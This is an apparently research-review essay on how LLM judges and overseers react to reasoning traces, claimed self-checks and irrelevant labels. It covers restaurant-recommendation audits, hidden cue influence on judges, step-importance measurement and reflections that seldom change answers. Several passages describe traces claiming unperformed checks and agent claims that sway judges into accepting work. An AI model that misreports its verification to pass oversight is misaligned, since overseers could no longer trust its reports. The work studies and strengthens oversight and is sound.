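The overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* read something closer to a reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from Yelp reviews of restaurants in three American cities. In one, a user asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a low price, good food and good service. The overseer sees four candidates, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. The recommended restaurant either meets every requirement or fails exactly one. In the flawed version, the assistant recommends Chateau West, and one excerpt mentions an "$80 substandard meal for two".

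The recommendation came with a procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. The trace had four levels:

- none;
- concise, with four steps that end in the choice of the best match;
- detailed, with seven steps, including one for each requirement that reports checking it and finding it satisfied;
- flawed verification, which adds to the detailed trace a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. If the recommendation was flawed, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed.

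Chen and colleagues generated the traces from templates, so sound and flawed recommendations came with equally confident ones. The traces gave no indication of whether a recommendation was right, and an ideal overseer would have ignored them.

The overseers were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They were warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told to check its claims against the evidence. Each overseer judged both versions of all 19 tasks at all four trace levels, with and without labels on the reviews, judging each combination three times. This produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

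These overseers caught almost every error, although practitioners worry that a polished account of checking will make an overseer gullible. They rejected 99.3 percent of flawed recommendations when there was no trace and 100 percent at the two most detailed levels, and in 98 percent of these rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. They also rejected a rising share of sound recommendations as the trace grew. The table pools the five overseers' judgments on unlabeled reviews.

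| Trace | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Flawed verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers' accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss to a shift in the criterion, meaning that the overseers could tell good work from bad about as well as before but objected on less evidence of a fault. In lens model terms, they gave the claims of checking a negative weight.

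The evidence that d' stayed flat is weaker than it looks in the table. Each row covers about 285 flawed recommendations. The overseers missed four when they saw no trace and none when they saw the detailed trace, so the z value for the detailed trace depends on the standard correction for perfect scores. If they had missed four with the detailed trace too, d' would have fallen to about 1.9. The results therefore fit a pure change of criterion, but the errors were too easy to catch to rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity. In their work on tool use, Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each question an evidence score and plotting how often the model answers yes against it. The slope of the curve corresponds to d' and its crossing point to c. An audit with errors that range from blatant to subtle would allow the same analysis.

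For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed trace prevents about 7 missed errors and causes 105 additional false alarms. It does more good than harm only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

On unlabeled reviews, adding the flawed-verification trace raised the two Claude models' false-alarm rates from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent, though neither model showed a statistically clear upward trend. The other three overseers reacted much more strongly. The table gives the percentage of sound recommendations they rejected.

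| Overseer | Unlabeled, no trace | Unlabeled, flawed verification | Labeled, no trace | Labeled, flawed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 | 96 | 25 | 65 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53 | 75 | 26 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 58 | 5 | 30 |

An unlabeled review showed its topic and whether it was positive or negative, but not which restaurant it described, so an overseer that read a complaint about price could not tell whether it was about the recommended restaurant. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points in these three models at the flawed-verification level. False alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed, so the ambiguity of the reviews explains only part of the overseers' suspicion.

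Confidence ratings would not have exposed the problem in the worst case. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. Gemma 3 27B's confidence averaged 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances, so a developer could use its ratings to send doubtful cases to a person.

Chen and colleagues argue that overseers reacted to the claims of checking rather than to the length of the trace, because false alarms rose from the concise level to the detailed level but not from the detailed level to the longer flawed-verification level. This is evidence against an effect that grows steadily with length, but not against an effect that levels off. A long trace that claims no checks would be a better control.

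### How both results can hold

The judges had different jobs in the two experiments. A judge that compares two answers has to pick one, so it can't show that it doubts both. If the "wait" phrase had made the judges equally doubtful about the two answers, their choices wouldn't have changed. An overseer that reviews a single recommendation can reject it whenever it has doubts. The same trace might therefore help an answer in a comparison and hurt it in an audit.

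The wording also differed. "Wait" casts doubt on the text before it, while the restaurant traces include claims that the checks are finished. Each claim gives an overseer one more thing to verify, so an overseer that treats unconfirmed claims as wrong will find more to reject.

A preference pair may contain nothing that settles which answer is better, so position and phrasing can affect the choice. In the audit, every flawed recommendation came with a review that exposed the flaw, so the trace could hardly hide it. Chen and colleagues' result shows that a trace did not make overseers disregard evidence in front of them, but it leaves open whether a trace could conceal an error they had to search for. The trace changed verdicts mostly on the sound recommendations, which had no equally decisive evidence in their favor.

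Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their scenarios with conflicting sources. When a trusted record settled the disputed fact, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-6 Sol were both right every time. When nothing settled it, reversing the order of the reports changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2.

But *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that an agent's written claims can make accept-or-reject judges more likely to accept even when the evidence is visible, though a reflective style alone had a comparatively small effect. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini all gave too much credit to chains of reasoning from which the experimenters had deleted middle steps. So judges don't always treat unsupported claims with the suspicion seen in the restaurant audit.

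Differences between judges might be enough to explain the conflict. No model took part in both experiments, and within the audit alone the effect on false alarms ranged from 8 to 38 points. Whether a judge reasons before its verdict does not fully explain the results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suggests that reasoning first helps judges ignore superficial features such as length and order, but R1 reasons before it judges and still favored later answers.

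An experiment could decide between these explanations by giving the same judges the same traces in both formats, with decisive evidence in some cases but not others. It would also need verdicts on the answers alone as a baseline. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) measures the effect of reasoning on a judge this way, by comparing its verdicts on whether an answer is correct before and after it sees the reasoning.

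### Judges seldom mention the cues that move them

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether a developer can learn what a judge gives weight to by reading its explanations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose between two texts and gave a brief reason. One hundred pairs were answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and another hundred were short stories from the LitBench collection. The experimenters attached an invented label to each text, either a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown), and then swapped the labels.

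GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72 percent of the time when that answer was labeled with the newer date and 42 percent of the time when it was labeled with the older one. This difference of 30 percentage points is the verdict shift rate. The cue acknowledgment rate, the proportion of explanations that mention the label, was zero for both judges with every label. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

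*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for dates, with the shift in percentage points.

| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: label mentioned | LitBench: shift | LitBench: label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
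| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories but never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it on ELI5, but they followed it about as much as the judges that didn't mention it. Explanations can also cite a cue that hardly changed the verdict. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its ELI5 explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

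The shift rate may understate how often the labels mattered. It compares how often a judge picked the first text under the two arrangements, so if swapping the labels changes ten verdicts in one direction and ten in the other, the rate is zero. The judges also gave only short reasons, so a reason that leaves out the date is incomplete but doesn't show that the judge was hiding anything.

These labels concern authors and dates rather than checking, but the overseers' explanations in the restaurant audit raise a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues had two models sort the overseers' stated reasons for 934 false alarms. When reviews were unlabeled, about 60 percent of the reasons were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This complaint disappeared when the reviews were labeled. Another common reason was that no review confirmed some requirement. According to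 one of the two models, this reason accounted for 11 percent of 592 false alarms without labels and 48 percent of 342 with them, a rise from about 65 complaints to about 164. Removing one ground for objection seems to have led some overseers to object on another. Their reasons concerned the evidence, even though only the trace changed between trace levels.

False labels can also change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare a summary written by a language model with one from an older extraction program, first without labels and then with the labels swapped. When the verdict stayed the same, they measured how much the wording of the explanation changed and whether it shifted towards the false label. With 1,000 summaries, they found substantial drift of this kind. A stricter procedure markedly reduced the influence of labels. The judge first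 wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then based its scores and ranking only on those notes, which it could not edit.

### Recognizing a cue and being influenced by it

Judges that ignore a cue have often identified it, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they swapped the records of two sources. In their scenarios, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 all identified the better source every time. Swapping the records changed Kimi-K2.6's choices by 88 percentage points and Grok 4.3's by 73, but GPT-5.4's by only 6.

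Qwen3.5-27B barely responded to the swap either, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether this could be because it sometimes failed to recognize the better source. They kept only the scenarios in which it had identified the better source under both arrangements. The effect was 0.68 points in these scenarios and 0.67 points overall, so recognition failures did not explain the weak response.

A model that responds weakly to one cue may still respond strongly to another. GPT-5.4 made little use of the sources' records, but its choices moved by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate evidence or from the same original record. Zhang and colleagues also found that restating the relevant facts, without adding a principle for weighing them, raised the effect of the sources' records on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to about 26. Adding irrelevant text of matched length reduced the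 same model's sensitivity to the order of the reports from 42 points to 16, which is another reason to include a neutral control in experiments that insert "wait".

The benchmark contains no self-correction markers, so it can't show how much weight these models give them. But it suggests that a judge could recognize a real correction and give no credit for it.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues call the stability of a verdict under edits to style "invariance" and its response to edits to substance "construct sensitivity". A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. They prove that neither score constrains the other, so a judge that ignores the phrase "let me double-check" may or may not notice a check that works.

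Researchers edited scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example by extending it to a new field, and others made it stronger, for example by deleting "may". Three human annotators decided which edits changed what was claimed. The seven judges changed their verdicts after 45 percent of edits that extended a claim to a new field, but after only 21 percent of those that removed a hedge and 24 percent of those that added an intensifier. Every judge was more sensitive to scope than to strength. "This looks right" and "I have confirmed this" differ in strength, so judges may also miss the difference in a reasoning trace, although the experiment didn't include reasoning traces.

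Filler that adds nothing to a claim is also hard to write. For the invariance test, Chen and colleagues needed longer sentences without a stronger or broader claim. Their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", and for 67 percent of the first 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of annotators judged that the strength or scope of the claim had changed. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11 percent, but the annotators still disagreed about the remaining sentences, and Chen and colleagues dropped the lengthened sentences from the analysis. An experimenter who wants to insert "Let me double-check" as an empty cue faces the same problem, because the phrase is itself a claim that a check is about to happen.

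## Which self-checks matter, and which ones judges pick out

Partway through a competition geometry problem, a reasoning model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Eighty-five steps later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how each self-check changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. Checking the setup left that chance unchanged, but checking point A uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52 percent to about 94 percent.

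The experiments with inserted phrases and invented accounts of checking measured how judges respond to text with no real checks behind it. Du and colleagues measured both how much each step mattered and how much judges thought it mattered. The two sentences differ because the check of point A names something specific to doubt, and a grader might reasonably trust a specific doubt more than a general one. Du and colleagues tested whether judges can use differences like this to find the steps that matter.

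### Measuring a step's importance

The measure comes from reinforcement learning and is called advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where

- s is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and a is the next step;
- V(s), the value, is the probability that the model earns the reward if it continues from s;
- Q(s,a) is the same probability once the model has also written a.

In the main analysis, a continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the same final answer as the original trace, and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues call the result "self-advantage". They also ran a version that rewards only the correct answer. The two versions agree when the original trace ends correctly. When it ends wrongly, a step with high self-advantage pushed the model towards its mistake.

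To estimate V(s), Du and colleagues cut the trace just before the step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations reached the original answer. They estimated Q(s,a) the same way, cutting just after the step, then subtracted V(s) from it to get the advantage. For the check of point A, the percentages correspond to about 26 of 50 continuations before the step and 47 of 50 after it, an advantage of 0.42.

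Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. In the worst case, comparing two sets of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations at every cut. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighboring steps, using an algorithm to divide each trace into stretches over which the value stayed roughly level. The estimate for a stretch of 25 steps, for example, used 1,250 continuations. They labeled the step at a boundary "consequential" if there was at least a 95 percent probability that the value had changed by more than 0.1, and if the change could be traced to that one step.

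The algorithm proposed 17,310 boundaries, of which 7,563 met both conditions, with a median change of about 0.31. The labels are repeatable. When Du and colleagues chose steps using half of the continuations, 97 to 99 percent of their choices held up in the other half. When they compared each step only with its neighbor, 10 to 36 percent of their choices held up.

The labels are also conservative. In simulations, the method found 96 percent of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of jumps of 0.15. When the simulated value rose steadily over five steps, the method usually attributed the rise to just one of them. It may therefore miss a self-check that helps a little at a time, or label only one sentence of a longer repair.

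### How often self-checks are consequential

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six sets: the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier American competition), MATH500, and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, answered each problem ten times, for 1,800 responses per model. Each stretch of text between blank lines counted as a step. The models have a "thinking mode" that produces much longer traces. Because resampling every step of a long trace takes a lot of compute, Du and colleagues mostly left this mode off, and tested it only with the 1.7B model on three of the sets.

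About 2 percent of the 1.7B model's steps were consequential without thinking mode, and about 0.5 percent were with it. Almost all responses to the AIME problems contained at least one such step, but fewer responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems did. An outside hint can also make the reasoning inconsequential. The 1.7B model judged 100 anecdotes in which a forum's readers had found the author in the wrong. When the prompt added that an expert disagreed with the readers, the share of responses with a consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent.

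Du and colleagues also had a language model sort the steps by type. In correct responses without thinking mode, self-checking and "uncertainty management" (expressions of doubt, reconsideration and backtracking) were most often consequential. The 1.7B model wrote few steps of either type, so its figures are imprecise, but the ranking was roughly the same across the three model sizes. With thinking mode on, calculation and uncertainty management ranked highest.

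A self-correction marker is therefore a meaningful cue in these traces, and two other studies support this. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model and found that planning and uncertainty-management sentences changed the distribution of final answers more than calculation or recall sentences did. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when local checks explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of correct steps rose from 64 percent before the correction to 84 percent after it.

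But a type of step can rank first even if most steps of that type have no measurable effect. If 0.5 percent of all steps are consequential and at least 2 percent express doubt, then at most a quarter of the steps that express doubt can be consequential. Many re-checks also have no alternative answer to consider. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), 84 to 89 percent of traces contained only one proposed answer, however often the model returned to it. A grader who wants to reward useful checks therefore has to identify them individually.

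### Scoring a search for rare steps

When 2 percent of steps are consequential, a judge that flags nothing is 98 percent accurate. Hit rates and false-alarm rates can also mislead. Suppose a trace has 1,000 steps, 20 of them consequential, and a judge flags 80 percent of the consequential steps and 10 percent of the rest. Its d' of about 2.1 seems respectable, but it has flagged 16 consequential steps and 98 others. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn about this problem with rare cases and recommend plotting precision against recall.

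Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential (16 of 114 in the example, or 14 percent), and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags (80 percent). If a judge rates every step, moving the cutoff for flagging makes it stricter or more lenient, and each cutoff gives one pair of precision and recall values. PR-AUC is the area under the curve formed by these pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the proportion of consequential steps, here 0.02.

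Even a judge given every true advantage would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. To estimate how far below, Du and colleagues split the continuations in half and used the advantages estimated from one half to predict the labels derived from the other. The resulting score, or "noise ceiling", was about 0.6. A judge could in principle score higher, because the estimates used to make the predictions are noisy too.

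### What judges and critics found

The judges were Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 32B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B, all with thinking mode on. Each received the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. This is more information than many graders get.

On new responses by the 1.7B model, PR-AUC rose from 0.021 for the smallest judge, roughly chance, to 0.065 for the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B. That is three to four times chance, but about a ninth of the noise ceiling. On the AMC problems, Qwen3.6-27B reached 0.080. Taking the differences between the judges' value estimates at successive steps gave results close to chance at every judge size.

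Du and colleagues then trained critics for the task by adding an output that predicts the value to the same four models. These did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer, scoring 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. On responses that ended correctly, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Among the half percent of steps that a critic rated most important, the stronger critics were right about 55 to 60 percent in wrong responses. In correct responses, the figure was 8 to 16 percent, and 18 to 29 percent on the AMC problems.

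In lens model terms, advantage is the criterion, a judge's PR-AUC measures achievement, and a trained critic roughly estimates how well the text could predict the criterion if a reader weighted its cues properly. In wrong responses, the critics did far better than the judges, so the text contained useful cues that the judges weighted badly. In correct responses, even the critics extracted little predictive information, which suggests that better weights would help a judge only slightly. The critics' performance is a lower bound on how well the text can predict advantage, since a better method or more data might improve it, but a critic with 27 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1.7 billion.

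In wrong responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, apparently because the model comes up with an answer at the end without having built towards it. Critics can spot such a step by its form, which may explain some of their success on wrong responses. When Du and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance. Critics were therefore better at seeing where a model committed to a wrong answer than where it lost its chance of the right one.

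These scores combine all types of step, so they show that judges rank steps poorly, but not whether judges overrate self-checks in particular. Measuring that would require comparing judges' ratings of self-checks with their ratings of other steps of equal advantage.

### Why the text reveals so little

A step's advantage depends on what is difficult for a particular model, which can differ from what a reader would expect. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar resampling method to models with up to 70 billion parameters. One problem was to work out how long a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. A small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed, which barely raised its chance of success. The chance rose much more when the model substituted the speed into an equation to find the length of the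 stop, which most people would consider the easy part.

To predict advantage, a judge has to estimate how often the model would have gone wrong at that point, but the trace shows only one attempt. People have trouble with a related task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people tried to identify which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

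The model's internal activity may be a better guide to which steps matter than its text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) defined importance differently, by whether the model could still reach the right answer without a step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, classified at most 60 percent of steps correctly, while small classifiers that read the reasoning model's activations reached at least 80 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger judge than those Du and colleagues used, so the small size of their judges probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

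### Needed steps with zero advantage

A low advantage doesn't show that a step was useless. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. The model has to work out each part, but its chance of success is already near 1 before every step, so no step has any advantage. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but still has to work through.

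This matters for self-checks because the more reliably a model checks its work, the lower the advantage of each check. Suppose a model has made a mistake, and in 90 percent of continuations it checks its work next. It reaches the right answer 95 percent of the time with the check and 5 percent of the time without it. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the value after the check is 0.95. The advantage is therefore 0.09, too small to count as consequential, even though checking raises the value by 0.90 compared with not checking.

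Du and colleagues prove the general relation. If π(a|s) is the probability that the model writes step a next, the difference between writing a and writing something else is

A(s,a) / (1 − π(a|s))

which in this case is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90. They didn't measure this quantity, because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same. Bogdan and colleagues approximate it by keeping only continuations whose next sentence is sufficiently different in meaning, but few such continuations remain when the model nearly always writes the same thing. A model may also supply the missing idea later, as *Thought Branches* (2025) points out, so leaving out a check at one point doesn't guarantee a trace without it.

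The same difficulty affects a broader conclusion by Du and colleagues. With thinking mode on, the chance of a correct answer stayed above one half at every step in 61 percent of responses, up from 24 percent. They take this to mean that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimate the chance at the first step from continuations in which the model reasons in full, so a model that needs its reasoning and carries it out reliably would also show a high chance from the start.

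Advantage therefore identifies the points where a trace could easily have gone another way, which is narrower than what most graders have in mind. A grader who wants to know whether a model would catch its own errors still needs a test with planted errors.

### From importance ratings to rewards

Judges that rate a step's importance badly may still be good at finding mistakes, which is a grader's more usual task. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on different kinds of step labels. Models trained on labels from resampled continuations were the worst at locating wrong steps, despite having the most data. Labels from a language-model judge gave better results, and human labels gave the best. A step's correctness is separate from its effect on the outcome, and the text seems to be a better guide to correctness.

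The results are more directly relevant to rewards for useful steps. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposed rewarding each step by its advantage, calculated with a different model from the one in training. Resampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so a developer might have a judge rate the steps instead. For correct responses, a reward based on ratings from the judges and critics that Du and colleagues tested would often go to the wrong steps.

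It is uncertain how far this extends to larger systems. The models that wrote the traces had at most 8 billion parameters, all came from one family, and worked mainly on mathematics. Du and colleagues repeated the critic experiment on responses from the 8B model and again found that critics did well on wrong responses and badly on correct ones. With thinking mode on, critics fell further below the ceiling. But the untrained judges improved with size, and none was close to the strongest models of late 2026.

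Du and colleagues also didn't train any model on scores from a judge or critic, so their results describe traces written before a model had any incentive to imitate the steps such a grader rates highly.

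## Reflections that leave the answer unchanged

Comparing a model's answers before and after a re-check shows what the re-check did, and takes less compute than resampling. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this for eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems.

Reasoning models often write down an answer long before they stop reasoning. Kang and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read 3,427 traces from each reasoning model and list every line that gave a candidate answer, right or wrong. Human reviewers checked 426 of these candidates and accepted 94 percent. Kang and colleagues treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Some reflections are confirmatory or corrective. In others, the model swaps one wrong answer for another or gives up a right one.

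Over 90 percent of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and usually less than 2 percent corrected it. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but it raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Some of these reflections contain no checking. Because gpt-oss-120b was prompted to record an answer every time it appeared, "m + n = 38" followed by "the answer is 38" counts as a confirmatory reflection. The 90 percent figure therefore covers repeated answers, only some of which follow a check.

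### Easy problems and hard ones

Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, the easiest set, but 4.3 on the 2024 AIME and 3.7 on the 2025 AIME. Six of the eight models gave more candidates on MATH500 than on either AIME.

This finding depends on how reflection is measured. After its first answer, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,300 tokens on MATH500 and 3,700 on the 2024 AIME, so by length it reflected more on the harder problems. Counting candidate answers also leaves out any checking before the first answer, which comes much later on a hard problem. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words instead and found that three small DeepSeek reasoning models used "wait" and similar words more often on AIME problems than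 on MATH500 problems. A grader who counts these words would therefore find more of them where the model is more likely to be wrong.

### How often an honest check changes an answer

A model's checks can be genuine even if they almost never change its answer, because most checks have nothing to correct. Suppose a model's first answers are right 90 percent of the time, and a check repairs 80 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 checks, only 8 will change the answer.

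Further checks repair even fewer answers. In the same 100 traces, only 2 wrong answers would remain for a second check, which would repair 1.6 of them. After checking every trace five times, the model has made 500 checks and about 10 repairs, so 2 percent of its checks are corrective. That is close to the share Kang and colleagues found, although the checks in this example are very good.

The repair rate, the share of wrong first answers that end up right, is more informative. It is 80 percent for a single check in the example and would be zero for a check that never worked. Kang and colleagues don't report it for their eight models, but their accuracy figures allow a rough calculation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 92.2 percent for first answers to 97.4 percent for final answers. That is 5.2 points out of a possible 7.8, a repair rate of 67 percent. This is a net rate, because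 any right answers that the model abandoned cancel out some of the repairs. The table gives the same calculation for four of the models. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67% | 19% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 28% | 9% | 2% |
| Magistral-Small | 50% | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% | 18% | 10% | 9% |

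The MATH500 rates may be too high. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly labeled an intermediate number as an answer, the trace would appear to contain a wrong first answer that was later repaired. Reviewers rejected 6 percent of the candidates they checked, and only 5 to 9 percent of these models' first answers on MATH500 were wrong, so such labeling errors could account for a good part of the apparent repairs.

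On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's re-checks were poor at repairing errors. Its first answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, and its final answers 82.1 percent. Checks that repaired 80 percent of the errors would have raised accuracy to about 96 percent, so the high share of correct first answers can't explain why so few answers changed.

Reflections that leave the answer unchanged aren't necessarily fake. A model that has misunderstood a hard problem can carry out a full second calculation and repeat the misunderstanding. A re-check may also make the model more confident in the same answer, and probes of its internal activations might detect that change.

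### Re-checks along the way

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at checks of intermediate results as well as answers. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four reasoning models, separating "rethinks", which change the approach, from "rechecks", which test something the model has already derived. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up about 40 to 58 percent of reflective steps, and 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed what the model had already derived.

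The share depends on how researchers find the rechecks and which problems they use. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, again using GPT-5 as the labeler. About 30 percent of these found or corrected an error, at least twice the share in the first analysis.

The experiment tested whether a model could stay accurate without its rechecks. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the system inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every detected recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three models. A selective version looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and intervened only if more than 80 percent of them had been unnecessary. This changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points and shortened traces by 8 to 9 percent.

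The differences are small, but they suggest that the occasional recheck that corrects an error has some value and that many of the others are unnecessary. If all rechecks were useless, suppressing them should not have hurt performance.

Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector flagged a candidate answer. This reduced token use by 29.9 percent and average accuracy by 3.8 points. Some of the loss probably came from the detector stopping the model too early. On the 2024 AIME, stopping the model lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although first answers were only 0.4 points less accurate than final answers.

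### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why models learn so much from traces full of reflections if those reflections seldom fix anything. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example traces. They chose traces where the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens. Traces with one candidate are shorter, so that set covered 6,754 problems, while the set with six candidates covered 3,405.

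Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned more from the longer traces despite training on half as many problems. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, the six-candidate set gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than the one-candidate set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and reflections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflections for 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces show the model several approaches to the same problem.

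These traces mostly repeat a right answer, so they contain few examples of correcting a wrong one. A second experiment therefore varied the share of traces containing a corrective reflection from 0 to 100 percent, using the same 6,000 or so problems throughout. After a wrong candidate answer, the trained models' next candidate was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time, and training on more successful corrections didn't raise this rate.

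Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Changes of approach

A model may also abandon its approach partway through. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) studied these changes, which they call reasoning shifts, in over a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with the kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1 and sampled traces throughout training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and the sliding-vehicle puzzle Rush Hour. GPT-4o labeled a trace as containing a shift if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of strategy.

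Shifts appeared in 6.31 percent of traces. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was correct in 2.57 percent of traces with a shift and 16.44 percent of traces without one. But these pooled figures are weak evidence of how shifts affect accuracy, because about five sixths of the traces with shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved.

On mathematics problems, the same model was right in 14.4 percent of traces with a shift and 32.7 percent of those without, a gap of 18 points. Problem difficulty explains part of this gap, which shrank to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. The gap did not reverse later in training. On crosswords, traces with shifts were more accurate overall, but comparing attempts at the same clue showed no clear effect.

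The gap also depended on the model's uncertainty, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured by entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In mathematics, traces with shifts were 22.9 points less accurate than those without among the 80 percent of traces with the lowest entropy, but only 7.4 points less accurate among the fifth with the highest. After adjusting for the problem and other factors, the effect in the high-entropy fifth was indistinguishable from zero. A shift was therefore a bad sign mainly when the model otherwise seemed confident, and it wasn't a reliably good sign in either group.

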